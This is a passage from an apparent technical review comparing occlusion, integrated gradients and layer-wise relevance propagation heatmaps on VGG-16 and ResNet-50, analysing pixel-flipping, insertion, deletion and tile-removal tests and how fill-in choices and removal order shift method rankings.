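The overlapping positions of the 32×32 occlusion patch divide the image into a 14×14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. The same patches cover every pixel in a square, so unless the software smooths the result, an occlusion heatmap has at most 196 different values for its 50,176 pixels. Ranking the pixels then means ranking squares of 256 pixels each.

For IG, the random starting points come from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over several noisy inputs. With $S$ starting points $\tilde{x}_s$ and $T$ steps from each, the formula is

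$$R = \frac{1}{ST} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x - \tilde{x}_s) \odot \nabla f\!\left(\tilde{x}_s + \frac{t - 0.5}{T}\,(x - \tilde{x}_s)\right)$$

With $S = T = 5$, the software computes gradients at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way along each of five paths. The output is not zero at the random starting points, but Samek and colleagues argue that noise hardly changes the evidence for any class, so the scores still add up to roughly the output.

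Five steps per path is few compared with the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. In their one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the correct relevance at $x = 3$ with a baseline of 0 is 1. The five-step estimate is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, because two of the five gradients are 1 and the other three are 0. Averaging over several starting points should remove some of this error, and pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores, so the effect on the test may be small. But the experiment can't show how well plain IG would have done with many steps.

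The LRP rules came from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and the code in Montavon's tutorial shows exactly where each one goes on VGG-16:

| Part of VGG-16 | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| First convolution | Special rule for pixels |
| Convolutions 2 to 7 | LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ |
| Convolutions 8 to 13 | LRP-epsilon, with epsilon a quarter of the typical size of the layer's summed inputs |
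| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 |
| Max-pooling layers | Treated as average pooling |

The epsilon here is large enough that a neuron whose inputs add up to a quarter of the typical size passes on only half its relevance, so weak or contradictory evidence tends to drop out of the heatmap. Even within this group, "LRP" does not refer to one fixed combination of rules. In a later chapter, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for the very top layers because it inherits the noise of the gradient. However, their main illustration uses LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which Sixt and colleagues had criticized, in the convolutions.

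ResNet-50 is not a simple chain of layers, so Samek and colleagues implemented LRP on it with forward hooks, pieces of code that run whenever a layer computes its output. Each hook replaces the layer's output $f_l$ with

$$z \cdot \left[\frac{f_l}{z}\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

where $z$ is the same sum computed with the tilted weights of the LRP rule, plus any epsilon. The value is still $f_l$, so the network's predictions do not change. But the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients, so the gradient passes only through $z$. For the earlier neuron with contributions of +3 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.25$, $f_l$ is 2 and $z$ is 2.75. The first input's tilted contribution of 3.75, multiplied by the constant $2/2.75$, gives 2.73, the same share as before. An ordinary gradient computation through the whole network, multiplied by the input, then produces the LRP heatmap.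 (The pixel layer needs its own hook.)

Samek and colleagues did not list which rule they used in which layer of ResNet-50. Readers cannot work this out from the table for VGG-16, because ResNet-50 has far more convolutions and only one fully connected layer. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose where to switch from one rule to the next.

### The pixel-flipping result

In their pixel-flipping test, Samek and colleagues removed pixels in order of signed relevance, so they removed the pixels that counted against the class last. They filled the gaps by inpainting and plotted one curve for each method and one for a random order.

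The vertical axes show the mean raw score of the class, not its probability, and run to 14 and 16. If there were only two classes, with scores of 14 and 8, the first would have a probability of 99.8%. If removing pixels then lowered both scores by 6, the curve for the first class would fall from 14 to 8, but its probability would still be 99.8%. The curves therefore show how much evidence for the class is left, and the network may give the same answer even after a large fall. They are not comparable with deletion scores based on probabilities.

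All three methods did much better than a random order on both networks. With IG, the score fell by far the fastest at first but then levelled off. Occlusion and LRP lowered the score more steadily, until no evidence for the class remained. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which Samek and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's more explicit structure, in particular its pooling layers.

A curve that falls quickly at first must level off somewhat, because every curve starts at the score of the intact image and ends when none of the image is left. But IG's weakness is that it left evidence for the class in the image at a stage when the other methods had removed it.

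Whether IG did better than the other methods depends on how one summarizes the curves, and Samek and colleagues did not report the areas under them. Consider two hypothetical curves that start at 14. The first falls to 4 over the first 10% of the pixels, then declines evenly to 0 at the end. The second falls evenly and reaches 0 at 50%. The first has the smaller area under it, even though the second reaches 0 sooner.

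| Curve | Score after 10% | Score after 50% | Average over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Steady | 11.2 | 0 | 3.5 |

The first curve is better after 10% and on average, and the second is better after 50%. If the first curve had levelled off at 6 instead of 4, its average would have been 3.7, and it would have been worse on average too. So anyone who calls IG the most or least faithful of the three needs to specify which part of the curve they mean.

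### Did integrated gradients find the dog?

Samek and colleagues explain the shape of the IG curve with a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog. After they removed the 10% of pixels that IG ranked highest, about 5,000 pixels, the class lost most of its score, but the image looked almost untouched and the dog was still plainly visible. They conclude that IG had in effect built an adversarial example, an image whose visible content clearly doesn't match the network's output. In their account, IG identifies the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but not the whole pattern that the network recognizes.

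Gradient noise makes this plausible. Deep networks can be overly sensitive to particular changes in single pixels, and these small effects add up over the many pixels in an image. If each of 5,000 scattered pixels lowered the score by only 0.002, together they would lower it by 10. Removing the same number of pixels in random order did much less harm, which helps to rule out the simpler explanation that any speckled damage confuses the network.

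The inpainting supports the same conclusion. A gap one pixel wide is easy to fill from neighbouring pixels, so most of the pixels IG selected probably changed only slightly. A square 16 pixels wide containing the dog's eye is much harder to reconstruct. The smaller changes nevertheless had the larger effect at first.

The IG heatmap may still be faithful despite this result. If slightly changing certain pixels destroys the score, the output depends on those pixels, and a heatmap that marks them is correct about the network, even if the network's behaviour seems odd to us. Samek and colleagues count the result against IG because their definition of faithfulness includes comprehensiveness. Elsewhere in the review, they treat a closely related question as unresolved, namely whether an explanation should include every feature the model reacts to locally or only those expressed in the input.

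IG's ranking might be preferable for finding a network's weak points. A method that finds the whole pattern would be more useful for checking whether the network recognizes dogs by their faces or by the grass, because 5,000 scattered pixels would show little about that.

The evidence for the adversarial interpretation is also weaker than the evidence for the curves. Samek and colleagues illustrate it with one image of a dog, and they don't say how often the same thing happened or whether the network's top label changed. Part of the contrast with occlusion comes from the scale of the heatmaps, since occlusion ranks whole squares and could hardly have selected isolated pixels. One could test this by averaging the IG scores within the same 16×16 squares, ranking the squares, and repeating the experiment. If the IG curve then fell steadily too, the problem would be IG's fine scale more than its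 choice of regions.

### Speed

The differences in speed are much larger and easier to interpret. Samek and colleagues ran the methods in PyTorch on a graphics processor, in batches of up to 16 images, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

| Method | Work per heatmap | Approximate cost in forward passes | VGG-16, heatmaps per second | ResNet-50, heatmaps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
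| Occlusion | 170 forward passes | 170 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| IG | 25 forward and 25 backward passes | 75 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 modified backward pass | 3 | 204.1 | 188.7 |

Occlusion takes 170 forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network, 169 for the patches and one for the intact image. The figure for IG is based on the rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, and the figure for LRP is Samek and colleagues' estimate. By these figures, IG should be 2.3 times as fast as occlusion, and the measured ratios are 2.4 on VGG-16 and 2.2 on ResNet-50. LRP should be 25 times as fast as IG, and the measured ratios are 35 on VGG-16 and 22 on ResNet-50. The number of passes therefore explains most of the measured differences in speed.

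Whether occlusion or IG is faster depends on the settings. If the patch moved 32 pixels at a time, occlusion would need only 50 passes and would probably be faster than IG. IG with 300 steps would take the equivalent of about 900 forward passes and be much slower than occlusion. LRP's speed advantage depends less on the settings, because even IG with 20 steps would take about 20 times as much compute as LRP.

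Occlusion is slow at producing fine detail. At the speed measured on VGG-16, moving the patch one pixel at a time would take about a minute and a half per image.

Running times differed less between the two networks than their operation counts did. VGG-16 needs about 15.5 billion basic operations per image, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues, and ResNet-50 needs 3.8 billion, according to He and colleagues. But occlusion and IG were only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, and LRP was 8% slower. ResNet-50 has many small layers, which use a graphics processor less efficiently, and the forward hooks add work at each one.

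Occlusion's 0.4 seconds hardly matters for a single picture, but at the VGG-16 speeds, processing all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would take more than six days with occlusion, two and a half days with IG and under two hours with LRP. Runs this large are useful for SpRAy, a method Samek and colleagues describe, which computes a heatmap for every image and then groups similar heatmaps to reveal the strategies a network relies on. On VGG-16, it showed that some "garbage truck" predictions depended on a watermark in the bottom-left corner of the picture. Newer hardware will have raised all the speeds since 2020, but each method still needs the same number of passes.

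### How much weight the comparison can bear

The speed results need little further support, but the pixel-flipping results need more, because Samek and colleagues do not state how many images they averaged over and their curves have no error bars. If the loss of score varied between images with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the average would be 0.8 for 25 images and 0.08 for 2,500. IG's early lead is probably too large to be due to chance at either sample size, but smaller differences, such as those between occlusion and LRP, might not be.

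The comparison also used only one setting for each method, although heatmaps can change a lot with the settings. *The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) shows this with a picture of a lit match that ResNet-50 labelled "matchstick". Sliding patches of 5×5, 29×29 and 53×53 pixels gave three different occlusion heatmaps, and the area of positive relevance around the flame grew with the patch size. Testing a single patch size therefore can't show whether occlusion in general is more or less faithful than LRP.

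Samek and colleagues make a similar point about LRP in another part of their review. They trained a VGG-16 to estimate people's ages from photographs. They first applied LRP-epsilon in every layer, which produced overly complex heatmaps with frequent changes of sign. A mixture of rules produced much clearer heatmaps, in which baldness, for instance, counted towards both the youngest and the oldest age group. They advise readers to try different parameters, but their comparison of the three methods did not include such a search. It used LRP rules that the group had already refined layer by layer, and IG with only five steps per path.

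The group was not neutral either, because Samek, Montavon and Müller helped to develop both LRP and pixel-flipping. They call their review "slightly biased" and say that it often draws on their own work. They also acknowledge that pixel-flipping assesses heatmaps only indirectly, and that researchers have not agreed on what an optimal explanation would be.

Favouritism is unlikely to explain IG's fast start or LRP's weaker performance on ResNet-50, since both results count against LRP, the group's own method. The claim that LRP captures the relevant pattern more completely than IG most needs confirmation from other experiments, because it favours LRP, depends on how the group configured IG, and is based on the later part of curves whose uncertainty they did not report.

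## Other removal tests on the same two networks

Several other groups have run removal tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with different images, fill-ins and settings. Some of these tests help check whether LRP finds more of the pattern a network uses than IG does. Others don't include LRP but show that the choice between IG and occlusion depends heavily on the test.

### Removing whole tiles

Schulz and colleagues divided each image into square tiles, either 8 or 14 pixels wide, and ranked the tiles by the total relevance inside them. They then replaced one tile after another with a constant value, once most-relevant-first and once least-relevant-first. They did this for the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images and rescaled the network's output:

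$$s(x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) - b}{t_1 - b}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the class, $t_1$ is the average probability for intact images, and $b$ is the average after every tile is removed. Both curves therefore run from about 1 to about 0 on either network. The score is the area between them, and higher is better. A random ranking scores zero because both orders of removal then lower the probability equally.

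For the invented dog detector, the heatmap that ranked both ears first had an area of 0.70 under its least-relevant-first curve (the same as its insertion score) and 0.45 under its most-relevant-first curve. Dividing the difference of 0.25 by the full range of 0.8 gives a combined score of 0.31. The heatmap that ranked one ear and then the nose gets $(0.75 - 0.55)/0.8 = 0.25$. Each heatmap did better on one of the two separate tests, but the one that ranked both ears first has the higher combined score.

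| Method | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, alpha 1 and beta 0 | 0.471 | 0.486 | not run | not run |
| LRP, alpha 0 and epsilon 5 | 0.462 | 0.467 | not run | not run |
| IG | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.401 | 0.424 |
| Occlusion, 14×14 patches | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.228 | 0.231 |
| Occlusion, 8×8 patches | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.162 | 0.130 |

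On VGG-16, LRP came first, IG second and occlusion third, with either tile size and either LRP rule. Chance can hardly explain this order, because even if the scores varied between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of an average over 50,000 images would be about 0.001. The researchers also had no obvious reason to favour LRP, since Sixt and Landgraf were among its main critics.

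However, LRP's lead over IG was only 0.014 to 0.051, depending on the rule and the tile size. The higher-scoring LRP rule had also given a cat and a dog nearly the same heatmap, so a heatmap evidently does not have to differ between classes to score well on this test. All three methods scored below Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer and reached 0.517 on VGG-16 with the larger tiles.

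Summing the scores within tiles prevents IG from selecting thousands of isolated pixels, as it could in the test by Samek and colleagues. IG still beat occlusion on both networks, but the occlusion patches here were small. With the larger tiles, widening the patches from 8 to 14 pixels raised occlusion's score on VGG-16 from 0.258 to 0.404, an increase larger than the remaining gap between occlusion and LRP. An 8×8 patch covers about 0.1% of the image, compared with 2% for the 32×32 patches used by Samek and colleagues, and removing almost any piece that small probably has little effect on the network's output.

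Schulz and colleagues also ran a version of Sensitivity-n, and the results support this explanation. They masked random sets of tiles and correlated the tiles' total relevance with the fall in the class score. Occlusion with 8×8 patches did perfectly when they masked very few 8×8 tiles, as expected. Yet the same heatmaps ranked last among those of the three methods when they removed tiles cumulatively, which fits what Ancona and colleagues had found on handwritten digits.

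The LRP software used in this test could not handle skip connections, so the test can't confirm or contradict Samek and colleagues' finding that LRP performed worse on ResNet-50.

### Deleting pixels and restoring them

In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) compared IG and occlusion on both networks but did not run LRP. They used 2,000 ImageNet validation images and calculated the insertion and deletion scores separately. At each of 224 steps, they restored or removed 224 pixels, using a blurred copy of the same image as the fill-in. They ran IG with 50 steps. For occlusion, they moved a 64×64 patch, which covers 8% of the image, 8 pixels at a time across 441 positions.

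| | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | VGG-16, difference | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion's lead | 0.21 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

The difference is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The last row gives occlusion's lead over IG, which is negative where IG did better.

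On both networks, occlusion won on insertion and IG won on deletion. On VGG-16, occlusion's lead on insertion was larger than IG's lead on deletion, so occlusion won overall. On ResNet-50, occlusion's lead shrank and IG's grew, so IG won narrowly. This change is weak evidence that VGG-16 suits occlusion and ResNet-50 suits IG, because the two methods have the same strengths and weaknesses on both networks and the overall winner depends on giving the two scores equal weight. A gap of 0.03 could also easily disappear with a different patch size or a stronger blur.

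IG's deletion scores, which come from ordinary IG without random starting points, fit the steep initial fall that Samek and colleagues found. They do not reproduce the later part of that result, in which IG left evidence for the class in the image. Deletion scores use probabilities, which can be close to zero while the raw score is still well above zero, so they could miss most of this weakness.

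That weakness shows up in the insertion scores instead. Englebert and colleagues consider it almost trivial that gradient-based methods do well on deletion, because these methods are meant to find the parts of the input that most affect the output. They take the poor insertion scores as evidence that these parts are not enough to explain the prediction. This agrees with Samek and colleagues' interpretation of their IG curve.

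Englebert and colleagues also tested gradient times input, which LRP-0 reduces to on a ReLU network. On VGG-16 it scored 0.37 on insertion and 0.12 on deletion, slightly worse than IG on both. This is indirect evidence that using LRP-0 in every layer would be a poor choice, but it has little bearing on the mixtures of rules that people use in practice.

The researchers warned that partly blurred images may not resemble natural ones and that their scores should never replace looking at the heatmaps, which they called the "golden standard". That advice is questionable for judging faithfulness, since a heatmap can look convincing and still be wrong. The researchers also suggested that a single heatmap can't capture both what happens when a group of pixels is removed and what happens when it is restored, as with the dog detector's two ears.

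Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, also found that occlusion did better than IG on insertion. They tested both networks on two other collections of photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC. They restored the pixels of a blurred image in order of relevance and averaged the gain in probability relative to the fully blurred image. Across all their results, they ranked occlusion above IG, and IG about level with the plain gradient. They attributed this ranking to noise in the gradient-based heatmaps.

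This makes it less likely that occlusion's better insertion result is specific to ImageNet. But Li and colleagues ran no deletion test, which is where IG did better in *Poly-CAM*, so their ranking covers only half the comparison. They also called out-of-distribution inputs a severe problem. In one of their examples, the probability of "aeroplane" jumped from almost zero to nearly one when they restored a few more pixels. If many curves rise that suddenly, the score depends on where the jump occurs.

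On VGG-16, Schulz et al. found a higher combined score for IG than for occlusion (0.453 to 0.404), while Englebert et al. found a higher one for occlusion (0.39 to 0.31). Englebert et al. used much larger occlusion patches, removed individual pixels rather than tiles, and filled the gaps with blur rather than a constant value. The larger patches probably helped occlusion, and removing individual pixels may have hurt IG on insertion, because scattered pixels are hard for a network to use. No study here varied these settings one at a time, so the contribution of each remains uncertain.

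### LRP against integrated gradients

Two further studies compared LRP with IG on VGG-16. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) used 5,000 ImageNet images and two separately trained versions of the network. It removed patches in order from most to least relevant, and LRP did better than IG on both versions. This is a useful repetition on more images, but it is not independent of the original comparison because Montavon and Müller worked on both papers.

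Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tested LRP and IG on both networks, using 752 ImageNet images and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule for LRP. They used a fidelity score where higher is better, on a different scale from the areas above. LRP clearly led IG on VGG-16, with a score of 0.098, but lost most of that lead on ResNet-50, where it scored 0.012. IG stayed within 0.02 of zero on both. Grad-CAM's score also fell, but much less steeply, from 0.175 to 0.128. These results give some independent support to Samek and colleagues' finding that LRP works better on VGG-16, though with a different LRP rule.

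*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed removal scores for LRP and IG on ResNet-50. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and set removed pixels to zero. Conventional LRP, which does not fully account for skip connections, scored 0.095 on insertion and 0.083 on deletion, while IG scored 0.052 and 0.062. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion, so LRP did better on insertion and IG on deletion. LRP also had the better overall score, insertion minus deletion, at 0.011 against −0.011 for IG. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognize 200 bird species, the overall scores were 0.011 for LRP and 0.006 for IG.

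All of these differences are close to zero. A random order would also score about zero on average, because restoring half the pixels at random gives the same kind of image as deleting half of them at random, so the two curves mirror each other. LRP beat IG in this test, but neither did noticeably better than chance. In *Poly-CAM*, IG's difference on ResNet-50 was 0.36. Both teams used IG on ImageNet photographs with the same type of network, so differences between the tests probably account for much of this gap, and the fill-in is a likely reason.

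Otsuki and colleagues' version of LRP, which divides relevance between each skip connection and the layers it bypasses, scored 0.563 on insertion and 0.018 on deletion. The difference of 0.545 was well above Grad-CAM's 0.371. Part of the gain came from rounding the final heatmap to about eight levels, which in a separate comparison raised the difference from 0.376 to 0.510. Rounding adds no information about the network, but it leaves thousands of pixels tied, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties. If it orders tied pixels row by row, the test deletes and restores connected strips instead of scattered dots. Even without rounding, the score was far above that of conventional LRP, so a poor result for one version of LRP on ResNet-50 is weak evidence of how other versions would perform.

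### How much of the comparison later work has covered

LRP is still much rarer than IG in tests on ResNet-50, partly for technical reasons. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that LRP-epsilon caused numerical overflow on ResNet-50 unless epsilon was so large that it spoiled the heatmap. LRP-gamma ran but gave very poor heatmaps, so the paper compared its new method only with the alpha-beta rule. Other implementations, including the one by Samek and colleagues, have evidently avoided these failures.

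*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used LRP-gamma in the first third of a ResNet-50, LRP-epsilon in the second and LRP-0 in the last. This mix of rules is closer to the one Samek and colleagues used on VGG-16 than the single rule used in most other tests. The network classified land cover in satellite images, so the results are indirect evidence about photographs. Neither of two measures clearly separated LRP from occlusion. When the researchers removed whole segments of the image in order of relevance, LRP scored 0.51, occlusion 0.48 and a random heatmap 0.44, where higher is better. The correlation between the relevance of removed pixels and the fall in the network's output was 0.64 for occlusion and 0.61 for LRP.

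*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on ResNet-50 but pooled its results across three networks, one of them a transformer, and three sets of images. Among 17 methods, IG ranked 5th on insertion, occlusion 12th and LRP 14th. On deletion, LRP ranked 11th, IG 14th and occlusion 15th. The insertion ranks reverse *Poly-CAM*'s finding that occlusion beats IG, but because they are pooled, they can't show whether the reversal holds on ResNet-50.

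Newer studies still mostly test IG without the other two methods. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (June 2026) ran insertion and deletion tests on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, but only for gradient-based methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) also used 1,000 images and compared nine methods, but included neither LRP nor occlusion. IG scored 0.397 for faithfulness, almost the same as the plain gradient (0.396), while RISE, which covers random parts of the image, scored 0.568.

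The table shows which of the three methods each study ran. A dash means the study reported no result for that network. Binder and colleagues (2022) also included ResNet-50 in their removal test, in which several LRP variants beat IG. Only Samek and colleagues report separate removal results for all three methods on ResNet-50, so no other study has directly compared LRP with occlusion on that network using ordinary photographs.

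| Study | Year | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues | 2020 | LRP, IG, occlusion | LRP, IG, occlusion | Curves without areas or error bars |
| Schulz and colleagues | 2020 | LRP, IG, occlusion | IG, occlusion | Small occlusion patches |
| Li and colleagues | 2020 | IG, occlusion | IG, occlusion | Insertion only |
| Englebert and colleagues | 2022 | IG, occlusion | IG, occlusion | No LRP |
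| *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* | 2022 | LRP, IG | – | Overlaps with the authors of the original comparison |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 2024 | – | LRP, IG | Scores near chance, except for the new LRP |
| Klein and colleagues | 2024 | – | LRP, IG, occlusion | Pooled with other networks |
| *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* | 2025 | – | LRP, occlusion | Satellite images |
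| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | LRP, IG | LRP, IG | One LRP rule, different type of score |
| *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* | 2026 | – | IG | Gradient-based methods only |
| *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* | 2026 | – | IG | No LRP or occlusion |

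## How the design of a removal test changes the ranking

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) systematically varied the settings of a removal test and found that changing the fill-in alone could move IG from first to last among three methods.

### Lost evidence and damage

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output in a removal test may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, rather than because the network has lost evidence. This effect can change the ranking because it may differ between heatmaps, which select pixels for removal in different patterns. IG tends to select thousands of separate pixels, while occlusion with large patches selects solid blocks.

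Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed how much the pattern of removed pixels matters on VGG-16. They removed pixels from ImageNet images in the order given by several methods and, as a control, in random order. Early in the test, the random order lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM's order did, whether they replaced the removed pixels with zeros or noise. The three methods that did best all picked out isolated pixels, as a random order does.

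They then combined the two patterns by taking the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removing them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or a fully random one. The advantage peaked when about half of the chosen pixels had been removed, and disappeared as the holes merged into a solid region. So the location of the pixels mattered, but scattering the holes lowered the score further.

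Wang and Wang's result suggests that the damage from removing single pixels with a crude fill-in makes IG look better in the most-relevant-first order, though they did not test IG, LRP or occlusion. The same damage would make IG look worse in the least-relevant-first order, which may partly explain why it won on deletion and lost on insertion in *Poly-CAM*. The test by Samek and colleagues was less prone to this problem because it used inpainting.

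Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, tried to correct the deletion score directly. They multiplied the probability at each step by an "inlier score", which is 1 for the original image and 0 for a fully grey one:

$$\text{corrected deletion} = \int_0^1 p(\theta)\, s(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the fraction of the image removed, $p$ the probability of the class and $s$ the inlier score. A separately trained ResNet-50 supplies $s$ by measuring how close the altered image lies to the nearest class. They used both scores to compare ordinary occlusion with their own variant, which discounts the network's output on unfamiliar images. Lower is better:

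| Network (ImageNet) | Deletion, occlusion | Deletion, variant | Corrected, occlusion | Corrected, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.111 | 0.084 |

On VGG-16 the correction reversed the order of the two methods, but both gaps are about as large as the variation between groups of 500 images. The variant also had an advantage in the corrected test, because both use the same inlier score.

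A more basic problem is that the correction only lowers the network's output. Qiu and colleagues designed it to address their concern that networks are too confident on strange images, so it does not fix outputs that are too low because of damage. A heatmap that quickly makes the image look strange gets a smaller $s$, and therefore a better corrected score.

### Fill-in and order of removal

Blücher and colleagues tested 40 combinations of settings on 100 ImageNet images. They divided each image into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 pieces and used two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training. They also tried five fill-ins:

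- the average colour of the dataset
- matching pieces of a random training image
- a single colour sampled from the image itself
- simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic content

The 40 combinations produced 17 different rankings of the methods in the most-relevant-first order and 23 in the least-relevant-first order. Their opening example compares IG, LRP and the plain gradient (without its sign):

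| Fill-in | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most relevant first | IG | LRP | Gradient |
| Random training image | Least relevant first | LRP | Gradient | IG |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant first | LRP | Gradient | IG |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant first | IG | LRP | Gradient |

Changing either the values that replace removed pixels or the order of removal moves IG between first and last place, whereas LRP always ranks first or second. Someone could therefore make IG look good or bad by choosing among reasonable-looking tests.

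To explain these shifts, Blücher and colleagues removed pieces in random order. If the network still recognises the original class after many random removals, the fill-in does little damage. They measured this by the area under the random-order curve. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model gave the largest areas. Filling them with pieces of other photographs gave small areas because the network receives contradictory evidence, even though each piece is natural. The choice of fill-in changed the area by 0.188 on average, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces.

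The area under the random curve also limits how far a good heatmap can stand out. If that area is 0.15, even a perfect heatmap can beat chance by only 0.15 in the most-relevant-first order, because the area cannot fall below 0. In the least-relevant-first order, the area can rise to 1, which leaves room for an improvement of 0.85. With a realistic fill-in and a random area of 0.6, there is more room in the most-relevant-first order. Consistent with this, the differences between methods in the experiments grew with the random area in the most-relevant-first order (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it in the least-relevant-first order (−0.92).

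A harsh fill-in brings the methods' most-relevant-first scores closer together, so small effects can decide the ranking. With the harshest fill-ins, a random order ranked above established methods.

### Combining both orders

Blücher and colleagues' remedy was to add the improvement over chance in one order to the improvement in the other:

$$(A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}}) + (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

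$A$ is the area under each curve. The random area cancels, leaving the area between the two curves, which Schulz and colleagues had already used on VGG-16. The combined score reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 settings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The variance of LRP's score across settings fell from 0.011 and 0.013 for the two separate orders to 0.0005 for the combined score.

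The combined score makes the ranking more consistent but can't guarantee that the ranking is right. It removes the general effect of a harsh fill-in. Extra damage from one heatmap's pattern of holes cancels only if it lowers both of that heatmap's curves equally.

Their final comparison used the standard ResNet-50 and 25 pieces. It includes PredDiff, a close relative of occlusion that removes one piece at a time and records the change in log-probability. The last column gives the improvement over chance for the most-relevant-first order alone. Higher is better in both columns, and a random heatmap scores zero.

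| Method | Combined score, simple inpainting | Most relevant first, diffusion fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient, without sign | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| IG | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| IG averaged over noisy images | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If PredDiff counts as occlusion, these are the only separate scores for all three kinds of method on ResNet-50 apart from those of Samek and colleagues. LRP and occlusion performed almost equally well, and IG did clearly worse. Occlusion probably did well partly because the pieces were large, each about 4% of the image. It did worse than IG when Schulz and colleagues used much smaller patches. The paper names the software used for LRP but not the rules. It is also not completely independent of the LRP group, because Müller, one of LRP's developers, commented on it.

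Adding noise to the image halved IG's combined score. Samek and colleagues also used noise in their version of IG, but they added it to the starting points of the paths rather than to the image. Their version may therefore have understated IG's performance, though this result does not show that it did.

The combined test favored PredDiff because it removed the same 25 pieces as PredDiff and filled them in the same way. Blücher and colleagues measured how matching fill-ins affect Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a piece over many combinations of other missing pieces. Shapley values scored 0.47 when their fill-in matched the test's and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. A similar drop would have put PredDiff well below LRP.

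### Pixels or tiles, probability or raw score

Removing tiles instead of pixels prevents the removal of scattered single pixels, but it also changes the heatmaps under test, because the software has to add or average the scores inside each tile. IG's neighbouring positive and negative scores then partly cancel, while LRP's mostly positive scores lose less. Occlusion benefits if its patches are about as large as the tiles.

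The best tile size depends on the fill-in. Blücher and colleagues found that constant colours and pieces of other photographs did less damage when the tiles were large, probably because they left fewer artificial edges. Inpainting did less damage when the tiles were small, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly.

A removal test can misjudge a heatmap if it records a different output from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a network with only two classes gives "dog" a raw score of 10 and "wolf" 8. One image tile contributes 5 to both scores, and another contributes 3 to "dog" only. A correct heatmap for the raw "dog" score ranks the shared tile first. Removing that tile halves the "dog" score, but the probability of "dog" stays at 88% because its lead over "wolf" is still 2. Removing the other tile only lowers the "dog" score to 7, but the probability drops to 27% and the predicted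 label changes to "wolf". Wang and Wang make the same objection to tests that record accuracy, which can penalize a correct heatmap even for a linear model.

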